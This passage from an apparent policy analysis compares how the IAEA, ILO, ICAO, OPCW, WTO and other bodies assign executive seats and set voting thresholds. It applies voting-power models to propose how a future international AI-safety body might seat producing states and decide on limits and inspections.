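Without a list, a state has to persuade an existing group to admit it, and no group has to agree. New members increase competition for seats (Davenport, 2023, *States Pass Resolution to Reform IAEA Board*). In 2023, 17 members belonged to no group, which barred them from all 22 elected seats. The Board could still designate one of them as one of the ten most advanced states in the world, but this would not help a small Pacific island.

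Kazakhstan had been trying to join a group for 30 years. Davenport thinks the groups probably turned it down because its uranium exports would make it a strong candidate for a Board seat. Kazakhstan's uranium may therefore have helped keep it off the Board, even though the original Statute mentioned Belgium by name because of its uranium.

In September 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to two, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible. Kazakhstan was still waiting two years later, when it announced that it would stand against the Philippines for a Far East seat. Delegations then negotiated a deal on the floor of the Conference under which the Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless somebody objected before the Board met in November. The threat of a contested election got Kazakhstan into the group within a few weeks, after three decades of requests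 had failed. Mayhew counts 12 states that were still without a group in September 2026. Most of them have not accepted the 1999 amendment, although it would give them an area.

### Votes and consensus

Each Board member has one vote. Decisions on the amount of the budget require a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. All other decisions require a simple majority, unless the Board decides, also by simple majority, that a matter needs two thirds. The Statute requires two thirds for more kinds of decisions in the General Conference, including amendments and the suspension of a member. The Board's quorum is two thirds of its members, or 24, so 13 votes can be enough to pass a simple-majority decision if only 24 members attend.

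If all 35 members vote, an ordinary decision needs 18 votes, so the 22 elected members could pass one even if every designated member opposed it. A budget needs 24 votes, so the 13 designated members could defeat one by voting together. They could also prevent a meeting by all staying away. Article VI does not bar a member from voting on its own case.

In 1985 Belgium said that no reform of the Board had any chance unless it preserved the "blocking third", and that Spain's plan for 44 seats did so. Mayhew doesn't say whose third Belgium meant, but the figures fit the Western states together with Japan and Australia. They held 12 of the 35 seats at the time and would have had 15 of the 44, in each case exactly the number needed to defeat a two-thirds vote when everyone takes part. The argument about extra seats for Africa and Asia was therefore only partly about representation, because those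 seats could also have taken away the Western group's power to block a budget.

Article VI doesn't mention consensus, but the Board usually tries to reach it before voting. This has made changes to the Board's own composition very slow. In 1970, after the Board and its committee had met nine times without reaching consensus, the Board sent five rival proposals to the General Conference without recommending any. One passed by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. Eight years later, when some states wanted unanimity for the next enlargement, Senegal reminded them that the last one had passed by a vote. In the 1990s the chair of the consultations assumed from the start that any solution would need consensus, and didn't find a solution.

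The Board does vote when members cannot agree and a decision is due. It had to designate an African member before the 1977 General Conference, so it voted between Egypt and South Africa. It has also voted on findings against Iran, Syria and North Korea. But no deadline forced members to settle the size of the Board, and they could always ask for another round of consultations. A vote on size would also have achieved less. A majority of the Board can replace a designated member by itself, but two thirds of the agency's members must accept an extra seat, and outvoted governments can decline to ratify.

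## Choosing members and seats for an AI body

Negotiators have to decide which states may join the body before they can allocate seats on its executive. Some proposals start with a small group of states, some would admit every state at once, and some sort participants into tiers with different rights.

### Starting with a club

In a club, a few states write the rules and admit others later. This is quick because few governments have to agree. Speed matters to Scher and colleagues because they expect that the longer an agreement takes, the more AI hardware will spread and the more the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain will loosen. But they also say that a halt must eventually reach every country, because otherwise less cautious developers would carry on.

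Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ FLOP that their draft allows. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on roughly 2,000 Nvidia chips in under two months. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 comparable chips at about $500,000, so 2,000 would cost about $62 million, which most governments could afford. R1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, but a state that had not joined could use better methods to train something like it without breaking any promise.

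A country that stayed out would still need AI chips, and the September 2025 draft uses this to give outsiders a reason to join, according to If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Parties could sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to each other but not to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, though the agency would monitor those centres, and the notes suggest banning rentals if necessary. The notes also raise the risk that a country joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws, so the draft controls the equipment more strictly than the chips.

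A ban on sales to outsiders fails if one of the outsiders makes the equipment. If the Netherlands stayed out, it could sell lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, to anyone, and the club would have to rely on Dutch goodwill or American pressure. States with no part in the supply chain have less leverage, but they can host a developer that wants to escape the limits, let smugglers use their ports, or ignore the club's sanctions. They can also put their efforts into another organisation, such as WAICO.

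### Admitting everyone, or admitting them in tiers

Universal membership leaves fewer countries where AI developers can avoid oversight. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, give several reasons for wide participation: no country is immune to an autonomous cyberattack, common standards make it easier for developers to comply, and new members bring money, staff and legitimacy. They also warn that some new members would have little expertise, and that some would have weak cybersecurity, which is a serious problem for a body that handles the details of dangerous models.

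Like WAICO, the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, has a broad membership without the United States. A 1994 agreement reserved a council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the underlying treaty took effect, which was the United States. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) attributes the American absence to the lack of votes weighted by size, but it describes itself as a rough note and relies partly on conversations with language models. American senators also had other objections, including to the payments that mining companies would owe, and the guaranteed seat was evidently not enough to overcome them.

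Tiered membership is a compromise. Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers for the network of AI safety institutes, whose initial members in November 2024 were nine countries and the European Union. Countries with an established institute would be core members, who would vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is at an early stage, would join working groups and watch decisions without voting. Other governments, universities and companies could be observers on particular projects. The secretariat would have permanent representatives from the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones at the time, and perhaps one to three rotating core members.

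A state can meet this criterion by setting up a good testing institute, so competition for rank would produce more safety work. However, core members could keep a state with serious safety efforts in the associate tier because they didn't trust it. Adan and colleagues suggest including Chinese organisations as associates or observers. That might suit a network that compares testing methods, but China would be unlikely to let a body halt its training runs if it had no vote in that body.

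*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing participants by subject. A core group would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Membership criteria could include a country's AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulation, and the group would review the criteria periodically. A wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The core group would also supply the steering committee, which could propose whom to invite to the wider discussions. Most countries would therefore discuss AI's benefits but not its risks, even though the risks also cross borders.

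The two proposals differ on what role companies should have. Adan and colleagues would admit them only as observers, because a larger role could lead to industry capture of the network, or the appearance of it. Velasco and colleagues want the leading AI developers in the core group, but would accept observer status for them if only countries could be members.

For an inspection body, it seems better to have tiers of access to information than tiers of voting rights. Every member could have a vote in the plenary, while only states with adequate security would see the details of a dangerous model. A state with weak cybersecurity could then move up a tier by improving it, without asking its rivals for political approval.

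### Three ways to fill a producer's seat

Even a universal body needs a smaller executive, and its drafters have to decide how the producing states get on to it.

The simplest method is to name the states in the treaty. The September 2025 draft does this for the five permanent members of the Security Council. Named states know exactly what they will get, but the list goes out of date, as the IAEA's list of uranium producers did.

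A treaty can instead state a criterion and let one of the organization's organs apply it. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, gives ten seats on its Governing Body without election to states "of chief industrial importance". *Key documents*, from the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), puts the Governing Body at 56 full members: 28 governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. *Who Decides?* (2019) lists the ten states as Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. Originally only eight states held such seats. South Korea isn't among the ten, although its manufacturing output is larger than Britain's or Brazil's.

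The ILO's constitution requires an impartial committee to consider the criteria before the Governing Body decides, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the full Conference. The IAEA offers no such appeal. The ILO's safeguards only help when someone starts a review, however. According to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026), the Governing Body agreed in spring 2026 to draw up the list afresh, with a committee of experts, and put the decision on its agenda for November.

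The third method is election within a category, which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) uses for its Council. The ICAO Assembly first elects states of chief importance in air transport, then the remaining states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and finally those needed to represent every region. Any state can put itself forward, and the Assembly decides by secret ballot which states count as being of "chief importance".

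In September 2025 the first group consisted of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States (ICAO, 2025). States outside this group can join the Council through the second or third group. Centre for Aviation's *ICAO Assembly elects new ICAO Council member states* (2025) lists India, Singapore and Saudi Arabia in the second group and South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the third. The UAE is home to one of the world's largest international airlines, so its place in the third group, which is for regional representatives, has little to do with its importance in air transport.

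Under this method, a state that fails to win a majority loses, even if no rival beats it. Russia has fallen short twice. In 2022 it was one of 11 candidates in the first group and the only one to lose. FlightGlobal reports that it received 80 votes when it needed 86, while each of the other ten got at least 147. The ballot was secret, but the invasion of Ukraine is the obvious explanation. Russia tried again in 2025 and received 87 votes when it needed 93, according to GDN Online's *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*. The Assembly did not accept its request for another round of voting.

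The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses both criteria and elections to fill its Executive Council. The Council has 41 members with two-year terms, and every member state has a right to serve in rotation. OPCW's *Executive Council* says the Council's composition takes into account geography, the importance of the chemical industry, and political and security interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets how many of each region's seats should, as a rule, go to the states with the most significant chemical industries there: five in the group of Western and other states, four in Asia, three each in Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. The regional groups choose these states using published industry data, but they can also consider other factors.

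| | Full members of the executive | Seats for producers | Who fills them | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 56 | 10 | Governing Body applies a criterion | No fixed term |
| ICAO | 36 | 10 in 2025 | Assembly elects within a category | 3 years |
| OPCW | 41 | 16 as a rule | Regional groups nominate, Conference elects | 2 years |

The OPCW compares industries within each region, so African states get three industry seats without having to compete with Germany. This would be harder with AI because several regions have no frontier developer, and a seat for the "most advanced" state in such a region could go to one that can't build a dangerous model.

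### Ranking the producing states

If an AI treaty reserves five executive seats for producing states and fills them by rank, which states get seats depends heavily on the measure used to rank them.

The United States and China have the most frontier developers. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. The other three seats are debatable. France has Mistral, and Adan and colleagues name the UAE as close to the frontier. Britain has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. Under a strict definition of "frontier", perhaps only two states would qualify, leaving three seats empty.

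The United States and China also have the most installed computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the total performance of the AI supercomputers Epoch could identify, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because many owners disclose nothing. All other countries share the remaining tenth or so, so one very large data centre could put its host country in third place. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia has set up a state company to build data centres. If these plans go ahead, the Gulf states could gain a seat or two.

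Abu Dhabi's campus depends on American chips, export licences and companies. Crediting its computing capacity to the host country would increase the UAE's share under the treaty, while crediting it to the owner or operator would increase the American share. For a safety body, it would make most sense to credit whichever state can order the machines switched off, but at such a site both governments might have that power.

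Choosing members by their role in the AI chip supply chain gives a very different list. The United States qualifies through Nvidia's chip designs, Taiwan through TSMC's factories and the Netherlands through ASML's lithography machines. *If Anyone Builds It* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors in AI chips at around 90%. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and most of it comes from South Korea. Japan has a good claim to fifth place because of its chipmaking materials and equipment.

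China gets no seat on this list. It has a large chip industry, but AI developers in other countries hardly depend on it. Adding gallium and rare earth refining to the criterion would put China back on the list, so negotiators would fight over which parts of the supply chain to count.

In the table, "possible" means that a state's place depends on how the treaty counts.

| | Frontier developers | Computing capacity | Chip supply chain |
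|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Seat | Seat | Seat |
| China | Seat | Seat | None |
| Netherlands | None | None | Seat |
| South Korea | Possible | Possible | Seat |
| Japan | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Taiwan | None | None | Qualifies, but may be unable to sit |
| UAE | Possible | Likely if hosts count | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Unlikely | Possible if hosts count | None |
| France | Likely | Possible | None |
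| Britain | Possible | Possible | None |

The United States is the only country that would qualify for a seat whether membership were based on chips, frontier developers or computing capacity. Basing it only on chips would exclude China, which hosts most of the frontier developers outside the United States. Basing it only on developers, or only on computing capacity, would exclude the Netherlands, whose export decisions could do more to enforce a limit than most inspections.

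ICAO's procedure suggests a way around this, because each part of the election considers only states not already seated. An AI treaty could give two seats to the states that lead in frontier developers, then two to those that lead in computing capacity, then three to those that lead in the supply chain. The United States and China would take the first pair. The UAE, France and Japan would be among the candidates for the second pair. The Netherlands and South Korea would take two of the last three seats, and Taiwan would qualify for the third.

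### Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, but most governments don't recognise it as a state, and China claims it. Under ordinary treaty rules, Taiwan could therefore neither join the body nor sit on its executive.

The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem for more than 50 years. Taipei ratified the NPT in 1970. The next year, the agency followed the UN in recognising the government in Beijing as China's only representative, and Taiwan lost its membership. Inspections continued under a 1971 agreement between the agency, Taipei and the United States, which supplied much of Taiwan's nuclear technology. The agency calls the island "Taiwan, China" in its reports and treats its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. China has tolerated this since it joined the agency in 1984.

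An AI body could copy the arrangement. Taiwan's authorities would accept inspectors at TSMC's plants and at large data centres, and the United States could again be a third party to the agreement. China would not have to recognise Taiwan's government, and it would gain information about where the chips go.

One difficulty is that the United States, not the IAEA's inspectors, ended Taiwan's secret work towards nuclear weapons. It did so in 1988 by pressing Taipei to shut the programme down, after a Taiwanese scientist had passed information to American intelligence. An AI arrangement might depend on Washington in the same way, which would be awkward if the dispute were about chips made for American companies. The other difficulty is that Taiwan would have no vote on rules about chips, which are its most important export and a larger part of its economy than nuclear power ever was.

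The World Trade Organization admits separate customs territories as well as states, and Taiwan joined on that basis in January 2002, a few weeks after China. A safety body could adopt a similar membership clause, though Beijing would probably object more strongly than it did in a trade organisation. If Taiwan couldn't join, its place on the executive would pass to the next state on the list, perhaps Japan, which has no control over what TSMC makes. Taiwan should then at least have a right to be heard before the executive changes the rules on chip sales.

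### Should producers sit by right?

The argument for giving producing states seats by right is that the body needs access to their data centres, chips and experts, and their governments can refuse it. A government that has a say in the rules is more likely to accept them and defend them at home. A seat by right also protects a state from losing its place in a hostile vote, as Russia did.

All this shows that the body needs those states as members, but not quite that they need guaranteed seats. The ten successful candidates in ICAO's 2022 election won so easily that they were at little risk of losing. Russia stayed in ICAO after losing and tried to get back on the Council three years later. But leaving ICAO would hurt a country far more than leaving an AI body, because its airlines fly abroad every day under ICAO's rules. The United States would give up little by staying out of a body whose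 main effect was to limit American companies. It would probably demand a guaranteed seat, and even that might not persuade it to join, given its record on the seabed treaty.

Reserved seats are very hard to remove later. In 1986 the ILO adopted an amendment that would abolish its ten reserved seats, and 40 years later it is still not in force. It must be ratified by two thirds of the members, including at least five of the ten states that hold those seats, so it needs the support of states that would lose them. An AI treaty could instead make every reserved seat lapse after, say, six years unless the plenary renews it. The holders would then have to justify their seats regularly, and other members would not have to organise a reform to remove them.

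A criterion that keeps up with the technology can reward what the body is trying to restrain. If seats go to the states with the most computing power or the most capable models, a government just below the cut-off has a reason to build more. The effect is probably small, because a frontier data centre costs billions and no government would build one just for a committee seat. But a government just short of the cut-off might well press a company to announce a bigger model or move its headquarters.

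Negotiators could remove this incentive by ranking states as of a fixed date, as the seabed agreement did, but that would make the list permanent and so worsen the first problem. A better criterion would be something the body wants states to compete on, such as Adan and colleagues' test of having a competent national safety institute. Another option would be to count only the computing capacity that a state has declared and opened to inspectors, up to a ceiling. Neither secret data centres nor capacity above the ceiling would then help a state win a seat.

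The hardest objection comes from countries, such as Barbados, that bear the risk without producing any of the technology, because no ranking of producers would give them a seat. ICAO and the OPCW address this by keeping producers in the minority, with ten of 36 seats at ICAO and about 16 of 41 at the OPCW. The ILO goes further by giving half its full seats to workers and employers. An AI body could reserve some elected seats for states that rely on imported AI, or give a few places to people outside government, such as hospital and power grid operators.

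It is unclear how much legitimacy this would add. Forethought cites a survey in which people who work at international organisations saw regional bodies as more legitimate than global ones. They also rated bodies as more legitimate when non-state groups had access and deliberation was genuine. This suggests that adding members does not by itself make a body more legitimate, but the respondents were insiders, and governments without a seat on the executive may disagree. Those governments will also want to know whether their representatives can ever outvote the producers.

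## Majority, veto and consensus: how many must agree

On a 15-member executive with five producing states and ten others, the ten can outvote the five under a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, they can do so only if all ten vote together. If the producers have vetoes, the other ten can't outvote them.

### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of how to choose a voting threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that every voting rule has two drawbacks. The first is the harm that decisions do to members who voted against them. This harm falls as the threshold rises and disappears under unanimity, because any member can then block a decision that would hurt it. The second is the time and concessions needed to collect enough votes. These increase with the threshold, and fastest near unanimity,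 where each of the last few members can demand something in return for its vote. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two, so it differs from one kind of decision to another.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply this reasoning to states. According to Forethought, they predict that groups of similar states will choose lower thresholds. An AI body that included the United States, China and Barbados would not be such a group. Posner and Sykes find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, and attribute this more to the difficulty of the problem than to the great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member can cast extra votes on matters it cares about at a steeply rising price, but concede that it may be too new or unusual to be adopted soon.

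For an AI body, the total also has to include the harm that results when proposals fail to pass. Unanimity lets a state block decisions that would harm it, but doesn't protect it from other states' AI systems. If one member blocks an order to shut down a system and the system then disables hospitals in another country, that country suffers a serious loss even though it was never outvoted.

### When nobody can enforce the result

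Buchanan and Tullock wrote about citizens, whom a government can force to obey a vote, but nobody can reliably force a large state to obey one. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) work out how this affects the choice of voting rule.

In their model, the members of an organisation repeatedly face proposals for joint action, such as a common limit, that work only if every member takes part. Success brings every member the same benefit. The cost is low for some members, who support the proposal, and high for others, who prefer the status quo. Members choose the voting rule before they know which side they will be on. They vote on each proposal, and then each member decides whether to comply.

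Suppose an action would bring each of 15 members a benefit of 1, and taking part would cost each supporter 0.5 and each opponent 1.8. Each supporter would then gain 0.5 overall and each opponent would lose 0.8. The action is worthwhile with ten supporters, when gains total 5 and losses 4, but not with nine, when gains total 4.5 and losses 4.8. If somebody could enforce the result, the best threshold would therefore be ten votes, or two thirds. In general, the best threshold is *N*(*H* − *B*)/(*H* − *L*), rounded up, where *N* is the number of members, *B* is the benefit to each, *L* is the cost to a supporter and *H* is the cost to an opponent.

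Without an enforcer, each of the five outvoted members can save 0.8 by not complying. The model assumes that cooperation then ends for good, so a cheat gives up all its future gains. It complies only if

0.8 ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *U*,

where *U* is the average gain per member per decision and *d*, the discount factor, is the weight that a government gives to the next decision relative to the current one. If each member has an independent 80% chance of being a supporter, *U* is about 0.24, and *d* must be at least 0.77. Governments less patient than that would not obey a two-thirds vote when they lost, and the best rule they could sustain is unanimity. It needs no enforcement because no member ever has to act against its own interest. But all 15 members seldom agree, so the average gain drops to about 0.018, roughly a fourteenth of what the two-thirds rule would bring.

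An intermediate threshold does not help. If the threshold rises from ten votes to 13, fewer members lose each vote, but a losing member can still save 0.8 by cheating, and the organisation achieves less that is worth preserving. In the model, the best rule is therefore either unanimity or the threshold that would be best with an enforcer.

Majority rule is easier to sustain when governments are stable, when the organisation makes decisions often, and when it can compensate outvoted members. It is also easier when members tend to agree, because they have more to lose if cooperation ends. In Maggi and Morelli's model, a growing organisation may switch from unanimity to majority rule but never switches back. They point out that the European Union and the International Standards Organization both moved in this direction. A two-state AI council that admitted more members might do the same, if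 its founders were willing to give up their vetoes.

In the model, high stakes make cheating more tempting, so for some values of *d* unanimity is best for sensitive matters and majority rule is best for technical ones. This result is less welcome for AI safety, because a body that followed it could easily update its test standards but would need every member's vote to restrict a dangerous training run.

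This advice depends on two assumptions that only partly fit an AI body. The first is that members don't know which side they will be on, but the United States knows that most limits on frontier AI would fall on American companies. The second is that members are equal. Maggi and Morelli discuss unequal members only briefly. They suspect, but don't prove, that powerful members have less to lose if the organisation collapses and may therefore need a veto that the others don't.

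The second assumption is that joint action needs everyone. This is roughly true of a training limit, because one large developer outside it could undo much of the benefit. But 14 governments can declare that a fifteenth has broken its obligations without its help. The model therefore supports a veto over new obligations much better than a veto over findings that a state has broken obligations it already accepted.

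Maggi and Morelli also suggest that members could expel a member that cheats instead of giving up cooperation altogether. That works for a trade bloc, because the expelled member would lose the bloc's benefits, but expelling a state from an AI body would release it from the body's limits.

### The power to act

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure of how hard a voting rule makes it to decide anything. The measure is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal. He called this the power of a collectivity to act.

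Fifteen members voting yes or no can produce 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of votes. Half of these contain at least eight yes votes, enough for a simple majority. A two-thirds rule requires at least ten, which occurs in 4,944 combinations (15.1%). If a proposal needs nine votes, including those of five veto holders, then all five and at least four of the other ten members must vote yes, which occurs in 848 combinations (2.6%). (This counts a veto holder's abstention as a refusal, although the UN Security Council does not do so in practice.) Under unanimity, a proposal passes in only one combination. A council of two that needs both votes can act in one of four combinations.

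Coleman's measure in effect assumes that each member independently has a 50% chance of voting yes. Governments usually negotiate a proposal before they vote on it, so support is likely to be higher. The third column of the table assumes that each member independently has an 80% chance of voting yes. In the last column, one member is the accused state and always votes no, while the others still have an 80% chance of voting yes.

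| Votes needed | Share of all combinations | Each member 80% likely to agree | Accused member votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 50% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| 10 of 15 | 15.1% | 93.9% | 87.0% |
| 9 of 15, including all five veto holders | 2.6% | 32.7% | 0% if it has a veto, otherwise 32.7% |
| 15 of 15 | 0.003% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 64% | 0% |

At 80% support, requiring two thirds instead of a simple majority makes little difference to the chance of a decision, while giving five members a veto cuts it to about a third. This is because the five all agree only 32.8% of the time, and when they do, the other ten almost always supply the four extra votes. The two-member council is far more likely to reach a decision than a 15-member body that requires unanimity, which is part of the appeal of the November 2025 draft, but that advantage disappears when the proposal is to inspect or condemn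 one of the two.

A high power to act isn't always good, because it also makes a useful limit easier to loosen.

All these figures assume that members decide independently, which governments seldom do. Suppose the 15 members form three blocs of five, and each bloc votes as one with an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance of unanimity rises from 3.5% to 51.2%, because only three decisions have to go the right way instead of 15. The chance of a simple majority falls from 99.6% to 89.6%, because losing two blocs loses the vote. Suppose instead that six allies always vote against inspections of one another, and the other nine members decide independently. Under a two-thirds rule, the allies can block these inspections even if the treaty gives them no veto, because ten votes are needed and only nine are left. Under a simple majority rule, the chance of approval falls to 43.6%.

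Consensus is easier to reach than these figures for unanimity suggest, because members who don't much care can stay silent. If each of 15 members had a 2% chance of objecting, about 74% of proposals would pass. Consensus becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) 166 members had a 1% chance of objecting, only 19% of proposals would pass.

### What existing organisations do

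In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the founding voting rules of 266 international organisations created between 1944 and 2005. By Forethought's rounded figures, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. In their statistical model, the probability of a unanimity rule falls from about 50% with five founding members to about 25% with 15, and is close to zero above 40. Other things being equal, an organisation for international security was 48 percentage points more likely to have a unanimity rule.

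Both patterns would apply to an AI body with broad membership and a security mandate, and they suggest opposite decision rules. The data show which rules states have accepted but don't measure how well those rules work. They also cover only the ordinary business of each organisation's most powerful organ. For the IAEA, a dataset built this way would record how the General Conference votes and leave out the Board.

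Formal rules also matter when nobody votes. Blake and Payton cite the Inter-American Development Bank, which makes most decisions by consensus, but where loan proposals have been withdrawn because they would have lost a vote. When members know how a vote would go, those who would lose have little reason to object and those who would win have little reason to concede much. Payton (2010) argues that in organisations that could vote, the states most likely to be outvoted are the ones that press for consensus. Consensus in such organisations, which include the IAEA's Board, differs from consensus in a body that has no other way to decide.

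There is some evidence that consensus rules make organisations less effective. In Panke and colleagues' survey on legitimacy, which Forethought cites, insiders also reported less problem-solving where decisions required consensus, and more where the secretariat was autonomous and where diplomats genuinely deliberated. But the survey measured opinions, and states may insist on consensus for the problems that are hardest to solve, so these results do not show that changing the voting rule alone would make an organisation effective.

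### The Appellate Body and the Conference on Disarmament

The WTO's Appellate Body was a standing court of seven members, three of whom heard each appeal in a trade dispute. WTO members appointed its judges by consensus, so any one member could block an appointment. The United States complained that the judges were inventing obligations governments had never accepted and were missing their 90-day deadline. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of one judge, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. By December 2019 only one judge was left, too few to hear a case, and the last term ended in November 2020. By 2025, 130 members had backed a proposal to fill the vacancies, and the United States had rejected it more than 80 times.

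The WTO's founders adopted a rule called reverse consensus to stop a losing government from blocking a ruling. Under this rule, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. The founders left the appointment of appeals judges under ordinary consensus, presumably because appointments seemed routine. The appeals court now has no judges, but a government that loses in the first round can still appeal, and the ruling has no legal effect while the appeal is pending. The European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeals procedure in 2020, but it binds only the governments that join.

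An AI body could fail in the same way. A state with no vote on inspections of its own sites could still prevent them if it can block the appointment of the Director-General, the list of inspectors or the budget. The WTO's general rule allows a majority vote when consensus fails, but this doesn't apply to the organ that appoints the judges.

The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva with 65 members, has been stuck for longer. It produced the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and negotiated a ban on nuclear tests until 1996, but it has not completed a treaty since. Its rules require consensus for everything, including each year's programme of work, so a single member can stop a negotiation without rejecting the treaty itself. In 2009 the members agreed on a programme that included talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. Pakistan then blocked the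 practical arrangements, arguing that a production ban would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks, and the talks never began.

The voting rule explains less of the deadlock here than it does at the WTO. Under majority voting, the talks could have started over Pakistan's objection, but Pakistan would not have signed the resulting treaty, and a ban without Pakistan would have had little value for India. The WTO's Appellate Body needed only new judges, and a majority could have appointed them because nearly every member wanted to.

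### Getting past one objection

One fix is to give consensus a time limit. The OPCW's plenary, the Conference of the States Parties, tries to decide substantive matters by consensus. If it fails, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and keeps looking for agreement. After that, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Under this rule, the Conference voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the secretariat identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia strongly opposed the decision but could not block it.

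The 24-hour clause in the September 2025 AI draft resembles this procedure, except that a simple majority decides at the end. For urgent inspections and emergencies, the body would have to shorten the period to an hour or two, or skip it.

Under its treaty rule, the OPCW's Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of all its members, or 28 votes out of 41, with no such waiting period. Fourteen members can therefore block a decision, whether they vote no, abstain or are absent.

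A second repair is consensus minus one, in which every state except the offender must accept a decision. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), whose members came from both sides of the former Cold War divide, adopted it in January 1992 for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments. That July, the other members used it to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia.

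The rule allowed only political steps outside the offender's territory, so it could not have authorised an inspection. Yugoslavia had accepted CSCE observers in Kosovo and two other regions, but in 1993 it refused to extend their stay while it remained suspended, and they left. An AI body that suspended a state might lose its inspectors there in the same way, so it would be wise to require states to continue allowing access during a suspension.

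Under consensus minus one, a state needs only one ally to block a decision against it. The CSCE's successor could not have used the rule against Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine unless Belarus had agreed. Under a similar rule, the European Union's leaders can find that a member has seriously breached the Union's basic values only if all the other members agree. When the European Commission began proceedings against Poland in 2017, Hungary promised to block such a finding, and the leaders never voted on one.

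A third fix is to exclude the accused state from voting, whatever the threshold. The League of Nations could expel a member by a vote of all the other states on its Council, and it expelled the Soviet Union this way in December 1939 for invading Finland.

Barring an accused member from voting may make no difference under a majority rule. In a body of 15, a majority is eight votes and two thirds is ten. Both thresholds stay the same when the accused is excluded and 14 members remain, so the others are exactly as likely to reach them as when the accused voted no. Exclusion does help when the accused has a veto. If one of five veto holders may not vote in its own case, the chance of a decision in the example above rises from zero to 40.7%. In a council of two, it rises to 80%, but only because the accuser then decides alone.

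Drafters would also have to say who counts as accused. If an American company trains a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi, both the United States and the United Arab Emirates might be in breach. Barring every state connected to a case from voting could remove most of the members that understand it. A majority might also accuse several opponents at once to take away their votes. A narrow rule would bar only the states the secretariat's report names as possible violators. Those states should keep the right to see the evidence and answer it before the others vote.

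### The defence of consensus

Governments have good reason to like consensus, because a state is more likely to carry out a decision it has accepted. This matters a great deal when nobody can force it to. The nuclear test ban shows what can happen without consensus. In 1996 India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, so the text's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. But the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. India is one of them and has never signed, and the treaty is still not in force 30 years later.

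A veto can also persuade a state to join. When bauxite producers formed an association in the 1970s, Australia was the only developed country among the founders and feared that the others would outvote it. According to Blake and Payton, the other founders accepted unanimity to keep Australia in. Blake and Payton also describe how Turkey argued in 2011 that NATO should control the military campaign in Libya, which France wanted to keep outside the alliance. Turkey disliked the campaign's ambitions and could have limited them under NATO, which decides by consensus. The United States might similarly prefer an AI body whose decisions it can block to other states setting rules without it.

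States sometimes accept majority voting if they can leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans examined organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weaker states against decisions they may later regret. In an AI body, the same clause would be most useful to the strongest states, which could leave as soon as a limit began to reduce their lead.

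Good compliance under consensus can also mean that the members agreed to very little. Blake and Payton note that rules everyone must accept tend to be only as strict as the least willing member will allow. A company can easily obey a limit set above anything it plans to build. Even a demanding rule can lose support later, when a state that once favoured it falls behind or pulls ahead.

The defence is also stronger for making rules than for checking compliance with them. A government that ratifies a treaty with inspections has already consented to them, after having time to read the text and the option to stay out. If it can then veto each inspection of its own sites, its earlier consent commits it to very little.

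## Weighted votes and separate majorities

A treaty can give producing states more influence without granting any of them a formal veto. It can give them more votes, or require separate majorities of producing states and of the other members. Either method can still let one state block a decision, depending on how many votes each state has and how many are needed to pass a decision.

### How 85% becomes a veto

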